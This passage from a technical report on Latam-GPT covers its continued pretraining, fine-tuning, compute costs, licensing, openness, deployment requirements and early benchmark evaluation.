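Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on regional text by 0.02 and raise the loss on mathematics by 0.10. Without replay, training pushes the weights toward this change, because the loss on mathematics isn't counted. If mathematics makes up 10% of the text, the combined loss still falls, by 0.008. At 20%, it rises by 0.004, so training pushes the weights away from the change. The two effects cancel when mathematics makes up one sixth of the text.

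The team has not published the share it used. It could not replay Llama's actual training text, which Meta describes only as "a new mix of publicly available online data" on Microsoft's catalogue page, so it had to find similar material. *Latxa* likewise used 500,000 random English documents, or 0.9 billion tokens, from a public collection called The Pile.

STEM text was a reasonable choice for Latam-GPT because court rulings and library records contain little mathematics. But it mainly protects the model's ability in science and mathematics. MMLU also covers subjects such as law and philosophy, and HellaSwag has little to do with STEM text or with court and library records. The English text and Python code in the corpus probably served as replay too, whether or not the team intended it.

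The run at 10⁻⁴ did not use replay, while the runs at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ did, so a difference in accuracy between the first run and the other two could come from either the learning rate or replay. Only the comparison between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ isolates the learning rate. Separating the two effects would require a run at 10⁻⁵ without replay or one at 10⁻⁴ with it.

General tests also measure only forgetting, which is one side of the choice that the slides call "Forget vs. Adaptation". A model that learned nothing new would do very well on them. To choose a setting, the team also had to measure how much each run had learned about Latin America, preferably with questions that were not in the training text.

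### Supervised fine-tuning

According to the model card, the team then fine-tuned the model on Spanish, Portuguese and English examples to improve how it follows instructions, holds a conversation and handles language tasks.

The penalty has the same form as in pretraining, but for a request *x* and an answer *y*, developers usually count only the tokens of the answer:

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

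For the question about the siege, the model gets a penalty for giving *Chillán* a low probability, but none for failing to predict the question itself.

Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond, while its facts come largely from pretraining. If many of the example answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, it may learn to answer confidently even when it lacks the information. The team has not published how many examples it used, who wrote them or whether another language model generated some of them. Answers generated by a US model could bring back the neutral Spanish that the project wanted to avoid.

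The examples also use special markers to teach the model where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. In the model card, the team warns that changing these markers can make answers worse or stop them from ending properly. Soon after the release, a user reported on LatamGPT's page that the model repeated the word "assistant" in a loop when accessed through a programming interface. Most likely, the model or the software around it missed the marker that ends an answer. A fault like this could also lower scores on tests that require an exact answer, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

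### The missing preference training

Florez's slides list a third stage, alignment by direct preference optimization (DPO). In fine-tuning, the model sees only good answers. In DPO, it gets two answers to the same request, and a person or another model has marked which is better. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty for one pair is

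*L* = −ln *σ*(*β*[ln(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))])

The preferred answer is *y*⁺ and the rejected one is *y*⁻. The model in training gives the probabilities *p*, and the frozen copy gives *p*₀. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the penalty responds to departures from the copy.

The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term in brackets becomes 1.39. With *β* = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.63.

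DPO could have been especially useful for Latam-GPT. Chileans could have rated an answer with local vocabulary above an equally correct one in the Spanish of Madrid. Brazilians and Bolivians could have judged which answers about their countries were clichés. More people could have taken part, because it is often easier to recognise a better answer than to write a perfect one.

Version 1.0 almost certainly skipped this stage. The model card lists only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as the main stages, and the repository's name contains "SFT", the usual abbreviation for supervised fine-tuning. The team may still have planned a DPO version, since TeleSemana reports that the Microsoft agreement of October 2026 is meant to help CENIA maintain and extend the model.

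### How much safety training version 1.0 received

Meta trained its own tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, another way of training on people's preferences. The aim was to make them helpful and safe, according to Microsoft's catalogue page. Latam-GPT did not inherit this training because CENIA started from the base model.

CENIA started from the base version of Llama 3.1 rather than the tuned one. Training on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text would probably have undone much of Meta's tuning, and the team would have had to repeat that work anyway. Poro 2's developers also chose base models. Starting from the base was a normal technical decision, but it left CENIA responsible for the safety training.

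It is unclear how much of this CENIA did. Florez labels the stage after pretraining "Instructions / Safety", which suggests that the team intended to do some. In the model card, the team describes the fine-tuning examples in terms of instructions, conversation and usefulness and doesn't mention refusing dangerous requests, though some examples may have included refusals. The ethics group's checks for offensive content may also have helped, but a model can give harmful advice in polite language.

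Developers have to add their own filters and monitoring to either model, but Meta has already trained its tuned Llama to refuse harmful requests. A developer who uses version 1.0 for a homework helper in Chilean schools should expect much less built-in protection. Before any pupil uses it, the developer would need to test how it responds to questions about drugs, self-harm or sex, including questions in Chilean teenage slang.

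## Computing power and cost

Continuing Llama's pretraining on 300 billion tokens took about 1.26 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. CENIA's team did most of this work on Nvidia H200 chips in Amazon's cloud and probably needed between two weeks and a month. In his slides, Omar Florez estimated six days on 128 chips, but 128 H200s can't calculate that fast.

### Counting the operations

Florez uses a standard rule: the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. When the model predicts a token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the weights afterwards takes about four more. For Latam-GPT, the rule gives

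6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²³

The alternative in the slides, a new 70B model trained on two trillion tokens, would need 8.4 × 10²³ floating-point operations. The rule behind this estimate leaves out part of the attention calculation, which adds perhaps a tenth to the total when the training text comes in long passages.

The slides correctly give the first total as 126 million petaFLOPs, where a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. Another slide drops the prefix and gives the budget as "126M FLOPs", which is too small by a factor of 10¹⁵.

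The project's true total was higher because the team also did trial runs and fine-tuning. There may also have been two long runs. In their case study, Soto and colleagues report a completed "first training" and say in one place that the model was trained on 200 billion tokens, but in another they give a target of 300 billion. A separate run on 200 billion tokens would have added 8.4 × 10²² operations, though that token count may just be the amount of text from partners.

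### Why six days is too short

An H200 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. At that speed, 128 of them would need 11.5 days for the training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of top speed is a reasonable result for a large training job.

| H200 chips | Share of top speed | 300 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
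|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% | 11.5 days | 77 days |
| 128 | 40% | 29 days | 192 days |
| 256 | 100% | 5.8 days | 38 days |
| 256 | 40% | 14 days | 96 days |
| 128, Florez's estimate | not given | 6 days | 39 days |

Florez's two estimates match the row for 256 chips at full speed if he rounded up. One of his slides lists "128/256" chips, so he may have mixed up the two sizes. Or he may have used a different speed. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the ordinary rate, for calculations in which half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, but ordinary training doesn't meet that condition. In either case, he would also have had to assume that the chips never wait.

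The slides give a more realistic estimate for a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, the size of China's DeepSeek-V3. The estimate is 14 months on 256 H200s. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, about 37 billion in DeepSeek's case, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. (The slide lists 3.3 zettaFLOPs, which is a thousand times too few.) To finish in 14 months, the chips would have to run at about 35% of their top speed. At the same rate, adapting Llama on 128 chips would take 33 days.

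Meta's training of Llama 3 405B also suggests a similar rate. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2025) report that the model trained for 54 days on 16,000 H100s, which calculate as fast as H200s. That would mean the chips ran at 49% of their top speed. The real figure was probably lower, because the 54 days appear to cover only the part of the run in which Meta counted interruptions.

Those interruptions came about every 2.8 hours, and faulty graphics chips caused 58.7% of the failures. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 128 chips would stop about once every 15 days. CENIA's team could therefore expect one or two interruptions, which would be a minor problem compared with Meta's if the team regularly saved copies of the weights.

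Neither the slides nor the case study gives the actual duration. In the case study, Florez speaks of coordinating "hundreds" of chips, which fits 256 better than 128. If there were 256, two weeks is the best estimate for one pass through the corpus, not counting trials and restarts.

### What the training cost

Florez puts the cost of adapting Llama at $360,000 and the cost of training a new model on two trillion tokens at $1.2 million. The new model would need 6.7 times as many operations but cost only 3.3 times as much, so the two estimates imply different prices per operation. His figure for the 671-billion-parameter model implies a third price per operation.

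| Training job in the slides | Operations | Cost | Cost per 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama adapted on 300 billion tokens | 1.26 × 10²³ | $360,000 | $2,860 |
| New 70B model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | $1.2 million | $1,430 |
| New 671B model on 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million | $3,900 |

A discount for renting chips longer might explain why the new 70B model is cheaper per operation, but then the biggest job should be the cheapest per operation. Fixed costs, such as preparing the data, could also explain some of the difference between the first two jobs. To explain all of it, they would have to make up $212,000 of the $360,000, which is a lot for a list that otherwise counts only computation. The three figures more likely come from separate calculations with different assumptions.

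The $360,000 is a believable price for the computing. At 40% of top speed, the job takes about 88,000 chip-hours, so each hour would cost around $4, a plausible cloud price for an H200. If the chips finished in six days, the price would be nearly $20 an hour, which is far too much. The cost estimate therefore fits a month on 128 chips, or two weeks on 256, much better than it fits Florez's schedule.

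The slides' estimate of $1.2 million for training a model from scratch looks too low. It works out to about $2 per chip-hour, half the rate for adapting Llama. At the higher rate, training from scratch would cost $2.4 million. Adapting Llama would then save about $2 million, rather than the $840,000 implied by the slides.

Soto and colleagues put the investment that the project had mobilised at close to $3 million, far above the reported budget of $550,000. The $360,000 for computing was about an eighth of the $3 million.

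### Why one chip can't hold the job

Training needs much more memory than running the model. With the usual method, each weight takes up about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that very small changes aren't lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of earlier gradients, which make the changes steadier

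For 70 billion weights, this adds up to 1.12 terabytes, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. The figure in Florez's slides is 140 terabytes, which must be a mistake, because all 128 chips together have only about 18 terabytes of memory. The intended figure is probably 140 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the weights but not to train them.

The slide also shows each chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, as on the older H100. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, the figure that CENIA's *Resumen ANID* (2026) lists for a Lenovo H200 server in one of its own equipment projects. A typical server has eight H200s, with 1.128 terabytes in total, so the 1.12 terabytes would just fit but leave almost no memory for calculations.

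The team combines two ways of dividing the work. Within a server, it uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's tables of weights among the eight chips. The largest table in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, or 235 million weights. Each chip can take 3,584 columns, multiply them by the numbers for the current tokens, and pass on its part of the result. The attention calculation is also easy to divide, because each layer has 64 separate attention heads and each chip can handle eight.

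The chips then have to combine their partial results, about four times per layer in each training step. For 8,192 tokens, each exchange involves about 134 megabytes, and 80 layers need 320 exchanges, or 43 gigabytes in total. According to the slides, chips in the same server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, so this takes roughly 0.05 seconds. Between servers, the speed drops to 50–100 gigabytes a second, and the same exchanges would take 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. The calculation takes at least 0.4 seconds on eight chips, so splitting every layer across servers could easily double or triple the training time.

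Across servers, the layout therefore uses fully sharded data parallelism. Each server works on different text, as if it had its own copy of the model, but stores only a share of the weights, gradients and running averages. The chips fetch a layer's missing weights from the other servers just before using it and delete them afterward. After processing their texts, the servers average their gradients, and each chip updates only the weights it stores.

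With two servers, as in Florez's diagram, the 1.12 terabytes come to 70 gigabytes per chip. With 16 servers, or 128 chips, each chip permanently stores less than 9 gigabytes and has plenty of room for intermediate results. The servers still exchange a lot of data, but they can fetch the next layer's weights while computing the current one.

The slides also describe pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips different layers. It requires less communication, but the chips with the last layers sit idle until the earlier layers have finished. The diagram doesn't use it, which is sensible for a 70B model on a few dozen servers at most.

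### Amazon's cloud and the centre in Arica

News coverage before the launch gave the impression that Latam-GPT would run on a Chilean supercomputer. WIRED called the University of Tarapacá's centre in Arica "a fundamental pillar" of the project and described a cluster of 12 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, at a projected investment of $10 million.

But the cluster was not ready in time for version 1.0. Soto and colleagues report in their case study that the team was using H200s on Amazon's cloud servers, and that the Arica machines were expected "in the coming months" and were for later versions. Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* gave the same account at the launch.

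The case study is less clear about where Amazon's machines were. It says that the model was "currently being trained in Chile", but later that some of the computing took place in small centres in Santiago, at Data Observatory and on Amazon servers in the United States. The H200s belonged to Amazon, and the United States is the only Amazon location the case study names, so the main run most likely took place there, with engineers in Chile and elsewhere controlling it remotely.

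Amazon contributed chips, and its staff helped speed up pretraining and worked with CENIA and Data Observatory on the corpus. Data Observatory's Rodrigo Roa says the hard part was turning a theoretical design into a working system of cloud clusters and distributed processing. The case study does not separate Amazon's engineering from Data Observatory's, so it is difficult to tell how much of this work CENIA could now do without them.

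The Arica centre seems to be delayed. On 6 December 2026, *Congreso Futuro* (2026), a programme on the Chilean radio station Cooperativa, interviewed David Laroze of the University of Tarapacá about a "project to install" a high-performance computing centre in the city. The programme's summary doesn't mention the H200s, so the project may be an expansion or a separate facility. However, "project to install" would be an unusual description of a centre that already had 96 H200s.

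If the university installs the cluster as planned, it could repeat Latam-GPT's continued pretraining in about 38 days at 40% of top speed. Training a new 70B model on two trillion tokens would take more than eight months, which is possible but would leave little time for other users. The cluster would be most useful for the smaller jobs that a research group does every week, such as fine-tuning, tests and trial runs.

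Whether the Arica cluster would save money depends on how much it is used. At Florez's price of $360,000 per cloud run, $10 million would pay for about 28 runs. The cluster would need nearly three years of continuous use to do the same work, and the university would also have to pay for staff and electricity. If the cluster cost $4.5 million, the lower reported figure, it would need about 16 months to match the cloud runs that money would buy. The lower figure may cover only the machines, with the rest of the $10 million going on the building, power and cooling. Twelve servers at a typical price of around $300,000 each would come to $3.6 million.

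Chile also has a second plan for shared AI computing. *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*, from the university's mathematical modelling centre (CMM), describes SCAI-Lab, a national supercomputing laboratory with funding from the state development agency Corfo. CENIA and the University of Tarapacá are partners, so the Arica machines could become part of the laboratory.

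### Energy and water

The case study gives no figures for electricity or water, though in it Florez says that coordinating the chips well had optimised energy use. As a rough estimate, 128 H200s drawing up to 700 watts each for 29 days would use about 62 megawatt-hours. The rest of the servers and the cooling might raise this to around 100, about what a few dozen Chilean homes use in a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $10,000, about 3% of the $360,000.

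Water use depends on the cooling system and the local climate, and there isn't enough information about the data centre to estimate it. The environmental impact of this one training run was probably minor. If millions of people used Latam-GPT every day, answering their questions would soon use more electricity than training did.

### How large the job was

By the same rule, Meta's original pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 98% of all the pretraining computation behind Latam-GPT. AlgeriaTech's *A Continent Builds Its Own AI* contrasts the project's small budget with the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to train leading models, but the comparison leaves out Meta's pretraining.

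The leading companies have moved much further ahead since then. *Elon Musk acelera Colossus 2* (Jofré, 2026) reports that the data centre behind xAI's Grok models was running about 550,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips in September 2026, and that Musk planned to add 660,000 more by the end of the year. Even if those chips were no faster than H200s, the 550,000 could do all of Latam-GPT's continued pretraining in about ten minutes at 40% of top speed. This calculation only illustrates the difference in scale, since nobody would split so small a job across so many chips.

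### Who has the region's chips

By Latin American standards, 128 H200s are a lot of computing power. The 2025 edition of the AI index by Soto and colleagues lists more than 121,000 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) of high-performance computing for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico. Supercomputer totals usually refer to 64-bit calculations, in which an H200 reaches about 67 teraflops. The 128 chips together therefore reach about 8,600, roughly the same as the index's total for Argentina. They reach about 127,000 teraflops in lower-precision calculations, but that figure is probably not comparable with Brazil's total.

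The index also says that Brazil has over 90% of the regional total, which doesn't match its own numbers. Brazil, Argentina and Mexico alone have about 137,000 teraflops, and Brazil accounts for 88% of that.

The 2026 Latin American AI Index (ILIA) counts graphics processors in 20 countries. Brazil has 87.7% of them and 92% of their processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*. Nogales (2026) reports in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* that Chile has 2.1% of the processors, although it ranks first in the index overall.

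That is less than Chile's share of the region's population, which is about 3%. Brazil has roughly 14 times as many chips per person as the other countries combined. Among those other countries, Chile has about a sixth of the chips and less than a twentieth of the people, so it is well equipped compared with most of its neighbours.

Canal-AR reports that the five countries the index uses for comparison (Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore) have on average 29 times as many graphics processors per million people as the region as a whole. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) instead uses the factor of 29 to compare Germany alone with Brazil. Canal-AR's version is more likely to be right, because it gives a clear unit and uses all five countries.

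These figures cover only the chips located in each country, though researchers can also rent chips elsewhere. For Latam-GPT, CENIA could use hundreds of H200s in Amazon's cloud before the Arica cluster existed. Having few chips in the country is a bigger obstacle for a group with no cloud budget and no agreement with a company like Amazon.

Running models is also less demanding than training them. According to TeleSemana, the telecommunications economist Raúl Katz said at the launch of the 2026 index that the region had enough capacity for the AI use expected around 2030. If he is right, Latin American data centres could serve models like Latam-GPT to the public, even if the next large training run has to happen elsewhere.

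Brazil is the country most likely to change that. In August 2026, its government launched an AI supercomputer programme, mainly to develop large language models, and divided the projects between Chinese and US suppliers, according to a Reuters story in La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Soberania Digital*, reports that one machine planned for the country's Northeast would cost a billion reais. That is about $200 million, or roughly twenty times the projected cost of the Arica centre. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) says that Brazil and Colombia are the only countries in the region that have set aside money for their national AI strategies.

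## What was released and how open it is

Anyone with enough computing power can download and run Latam-GPT. Outsiders can't yet repeat its training or check what text went into it, because CENIA has published the finished weights but little of the material used to produce them.

### Which parts are public

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights (version 1.0) | Public since 29 May 2026 |
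| Weights from before fine-tuning | Not on the project's model list in late July 2026 |
| Corpus | Promised "soon", no sign of release by late 2026 |
| Data catalogue | Promised "soon", no sign of release by late 2026 |
| Technical report | Promised "soon", no sign of release by late 2026 |
| Training code | Only the code for filtering web pages is public |
| Benchmarks | Outsiders can run CHOCLO and a trial version of Trueque |
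| Wayra, the perplexity estimator | Public |
| Filtered Spanish web pages | Public |

The model card on Hugging Face has a placeholder where the link to the corpus should be. TeleSemana's 30 October report on the Microsoft agreement gives the size of the training text but does not mention a release of the corpus, the catalogue or the technical report.

The corpus may be late because of unresolved questions about partners' consent, copyright and personal data. The absence of a catalogue is harder to explain, because a catalogue would only describe the sources and would raise far fewer of these problems.

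The press has sometimes described a much fuller release. According to Convergencia Research's article *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (April 2026), the project released code, data and files in February. The weights were still private in April. The article may be referring to the dataset of Spanish web pages, since Latam-GPT's page for it links to the filter code on the software-sharing site GitHub.

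The two regional benchmarks are CHOCLO and Trueque. CHOCLO comes with its own scoring method, which Araujo explains in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. He also ran a 500-question trial version of Trueque for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*.

CENIA has not released the weights from before fine-tuning, which mainly affects other developers. A university that wants to train Latam-GPT on its own example answers has to start from the version CENIA has already tuned, including any faults the tuning introduced.

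Other regional projects have published more. The developers of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, also continued the pretraining of another company's models, two from Nvidia. They released the weights of both resulting models from before fine-tuning and described the training in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, lists each fine-tuning dataset with its licence and size, including one of just 10,741,619 tokens. According to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*, that model's Spanish developers published all their training scripts and settings.

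### What Meta's licence allows

Version 1.0 comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, which covers Meta's own models and models that others build from them. The license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights free of charge, including for commercial purposes. Meta recognizes CENIA as the owner of the changes it made, but CENIA can't remove Meta's conditions.

Anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. Digevo, for example, would have to do this if it built an airline's customer-service bot on Latam-GPT.

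Anyone who distributes a model built from Llama must also begin its name with "Llama", which is why the repository is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. The model's formal name follows this rule, but Latam-GPT, the name officials and journalists use, doesn't.

The same naming rule covers models trained on Llama's output. If a Peruvian university used Latam-GPT to write example answers and trained a new model on them, it would have to start the new model's name with "Llama". Read literally, the rule also applies to Wayra, because its developers trained it to predict a Llama model's perplexity scores.

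Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024, the month before Llama 3.1 came out, need separate permission from Meta, which can refuse. Companies that grew past 700 million later are not affected. The limit is unlikely to affect any Latin American company, since the whole region has fewer than 700 million people. Microsoft was certainly above the limit, but it offers Llama in its own catalogue and presumably has an agreement with Meta.

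Meta's rules on acceptable use affect more people. They prohibit obvious abuses such as fraud, malware and planning violence, as well as military use, operating critical infrastructure and practising law or medicine without a licence. A Chilean electricity company could use Latam-GPT to summarise customers' complaints but not to control the grid. Meta has made exceptions for the US military and some allied countries, and a Latin American defence ministry would need one to use Latam-GPT.

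If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end that user's licence, and the user must then delete the model. California law governs any dispute.

The licence for later versions is an open question. TeleSemana notes that the October memorandum with Microsoft doesn't specify the terms on which others may use, modify or redistribute the model. The model card sets these terms for version 1.0, but CENIA could choose different ones if it built a new version on a different base model.

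### Whether Latam-GPT is open source

Many people call Latam-GPT open source. The Buenos Aires Times did so on the day of the launch, as did Linna (2026) in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, an article for the European Commission's observatory of open-source software. Florez's slides list it under "Open Source Regional Llms" with models such as OLMo, whose US developers also publish their training data and code. The team more cautiously calls it "open" in the model card.

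The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Its developers must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They can withhold data they have no right to share, but must still describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it.

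Latam-GPT doesn't meet this definition. The weights are public, but Meta's licence prohibits some uses and requires some companies to ask permission. The training code is missing, and the model card describes the corpus too briefly and generally for anyone to build an equivalent.

CENIA can fix only part of this. Even if it published its code and a full catalogue, the catalogue would cover about 2% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. Meta has not described the rest in detail, and its restrictions on use would still apply. To meet the definition, CENIA would have to switch to a base model that itself meets it.

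There is still a reasonable case for calling Latam-GPT open source in a loose sense. A developer in Bolivia can download it, examine its weights, train it further and sell the result without paying or contacting anyone. That covers most of what people want from open-source software, and is much more than they can do with a model available only through a company's website. Meta itself calls its Llama models open source.

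Specialists disagree about how the term "open source" should apply to AI. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, while developers often change a language model by training its weights further, without seeing the original training data. Some critics consider the Open Source Initiative's definition too lenient because it doesn't require developers to release all the training data.

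"Open weights" is still the better description. It is just as short, and it doesn't suggest that CENIA has released code and data, a mistake that Convergencia Research seems to have made.

### What it takes to run the model

At two bytes each, the weights alone need 140 gigabytes of memory, and conversations need more. While the model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For each token, Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value:

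2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840

At two bytes per number, this is about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, adds about 11 gigabytes. With 14 such conversations at once, the intermediate results would take up more memory than the weights.

Developers can shrink the weights by storing each one with fewer bits, a method called quantization.

| Bits per weight | Weights | Weights and one 32,768-token conversation | Hardware that would be enough |
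|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 151 GB | two H200s |
| 8 | 70 GB | 81 GB | one H200 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 46 GB | one 48 GB workstation card, for shorter conversations |

In practice, a 4-bit version takes up closer to 40 gigabytes, because it also stores a scale for each small block of weights. A workstation card still costs thousands of dollars, but a university department is much more likely to own one than a pair of H200s.

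Compression rounds a model's weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a simple 4-bit method has seven steps between zero and 0.08, each about 0.0114. The software rounds a weight of 0.030 to the third step and stores it as 0.034, an error of 14%. With 8 bits there are 127 steps, so it stores the same weight as 0.0302, an error of less than 1%. The model can still work with rounded weights because many of the errors cancel out when it adds up thousands of products.

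In tests, other Llama models usually lose almost no quality when compressed to 8 bits and a little when compressed to 4. Both formats are common for models of this size. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* is an 8-bit version of Meta's tuned model, and *Llama-3.1-Tango-70b-bnb_4b* is a 4-bit version of another Llama adapted for Spanish. The Latam-GPT team gives memory requirements only for 16-bit weights in the model card and includes no measurements of how compression would affect quality.

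The loss from compression could be greater on the facts that CENIA added. If the model scores Chillán only slightly higher than Montevideo as an answer, a small rounding error can reverse the order. Latam-GPT led Meta's tuned Llama by only about two percentage points on CHOCLO, so a compressed version could easily lose that advantage. Running CHOCLO on the full and 4-bit versions before using the 4-bit weights would show how much accuracy is lost.

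Renting two H200s for a year to run a 16-bit copy of the model would cost around $70,000, at the price of about $4 per chip-hour implied by Florez's training estimate. An 8-bit copy on one H200 would cost half as much. At the same hourly price, Microsoft's $250,000 in credits would pay for about ten 16-bit copies running continuously from the end of October 2026 until the credits expire in February 2027. Ten copies would be enough for trials in a few institutions but not for a service with millions of users.

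A small organisation would probably do better to use a hosting company. Featherless offers Latam-GPT in an 8-bit format, with conversations of up to 32,768 tokens. But users' questions then go to an outside company, which a hospital or a court may not be able to accept.

There is also a much smaller model with a similar name. Featherless' *latamgpt-1b-sft* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that would fit on an ordinary laptop. It appeared in July 2026 under a personal account. Its developer fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on examples that include Chilean conversations. The model did not go through Latam-GPT's continued pretraining, so it is a poor guide to how Latam-GPT performs.

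### The team's advice to developers

In the model card, the team recommends version 1.0 for research, experiments and commercial applications in Latin America, and lists tasks such as summarising, classifying and drafting text. The team is most confident about uses where regional language or cultural references affect the quality of an answer.

The warning against using the model without additional controls covers health, education, finance, justice and public safety, which are most of the areas where governments would want to use it. The team asks developers to test the model in the area where they plan to use it, watch for errors and misuse, and give users a way to report problems.

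It recommends filters on input and output "when appropriate". In a homework helper, an input filter would check a pupil's message before the model received it, and an output filter would check the answer before the pupil saw it. An innocent question can still get a harmful answer, so the output filter can catch problems that the input filter misses.

The team doesn't name a filter. One option is Meta's Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe and supports Spanish and Portuguese. A developer would still have to test it on local slang, because a filter that doesn't recognize a Chilean word for a drug won't block a question that uses it.

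Using filters "when appropriate" is weak advice for a model that seems to have had little safety training. Developers should treat both filters as necessary for any service open to the public, especially one used by children.

### Who has used it so far

There is little evidence of use. LatamGPT's Hugging Face page listed 891 downloads of version 1.0 in the month to late July 2026. Wayra, a tool that only specialists would want, had more than twice as many, at about 1,980.

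Download counts measure use only roughly. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one engineer who restarts a server several times can add several downloads, while Featherless may need only one download to serve all its customers. Copies under other names have their own counts, though one re-upload had only 13 downloads in a month. Still, judging by the 891 downloads, the users seem to have been mostly researchers and curious developers.

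The report that the model kept repeating the word "assistant" is one of the few public records of someone trying to use it. The user's Hugging Face activity page shows that the discussion began around 17 June, less than three weeks after the release. A member of the project's group joined the discussion about 11 days later. The project's list shows that the model was last updated on 8 June, so if the fault was in the released files, it was still there in late July.

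Several organisations have announced plans to use Latam-GPT. On 6 March, almost three months before outsiders could download the model, fundsforNGOs (2026) called its planned use by education ministries under the UNESCO agreement an early milestone of the partnership. WSIMG-UN, a research group that offered to contribute Colombian Spanish text, planned a pilot to adapt the model for finance in 2024–2025, before version 1.0 existed. Neither plan has led to published results, and the team advises extra controls in both areas.

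The same is true of Digevo's customer-service bots. Some companies may have adopted Latam-GPT without announcing it, but CENIA would have reason to publicize a successful deployment in an airline or a ministry.

Chile's government has also turned to OpenAI for some of its AI needs. Their November agreement begins with free training for civil servants, but public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they decide to develop, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Those projects could compete directly with Latam-GPT.

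## What the released model knows: benchmark results

CENIA released Latam-GPT without benchmark scores, so outsiders had to test it. Vladimir Araujo did so in June 2026, within weeks of the release. In Spanish, Latam-GPT did slightly better than Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B on questions about Latin America, but much worse on academic subjects and school mathematics.

Araujo has some ties to the project. He wrote a paper with Álvaro Soto and three others in 2021, and he says in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that he knows some of the people behind the model. But several of his results are unfavourable to the model, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

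### How CENIA made its two benchmarks

Both regional benchmarks in Araujo's evaluation came from CENIA. The larger one, CHOCLO, has 104,847 questions on food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures.

According to Florez's slides, the team built CHOCLO from Wikidata, a free database and sister project of Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as labeled links between items. For example, a link labeled "place of birth" connects Gabriela Mistral to the town of Vicuña. The team selected popular items related to Latin America, joined their links into a network and generated questions from it. The Mistral link could become "Where was Gabriela Mistral born?", with "Vicuña" as the reference answer. LatamQA, the multiple-choice test by Karmim and colleagues, has similar questions, such as which Mexican state is known for a traditional dish called *memela* (Puebla).

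The slides give a total of 200,000 questions, almost twice as many as CENIA released. The team may have discarded the weaker half, or kept some questions private so that developers could not train on them.

CHOCLO has easy, intermediate and hard questions. The three groups must be almost the same size, because the simple average of a model's three scores matches its overall score. The total number of questions is also divisible by three. The team may therefore have written one question at each level for each of 34,949 items.

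The team built the second benchmark, Trueque ("barter"), from people's conversations on Copuchat, which it cleaned and filtered into roughly 2,000 pairs of questions and answers. Araujo used the trial version, which has 500 pairs. A Chilean user might ask, for example, what people eat at *once*, the country's evening tea. Such a question has several good answers, unlike the question of where Mistral was born.

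Trueque is probably the better guide to what users want to know, since people don't choose their questions by going through a database. But it's much smaller, and people trying a Latin American chatbot may ask it more about local culture than they would ask an ordinary assistant.

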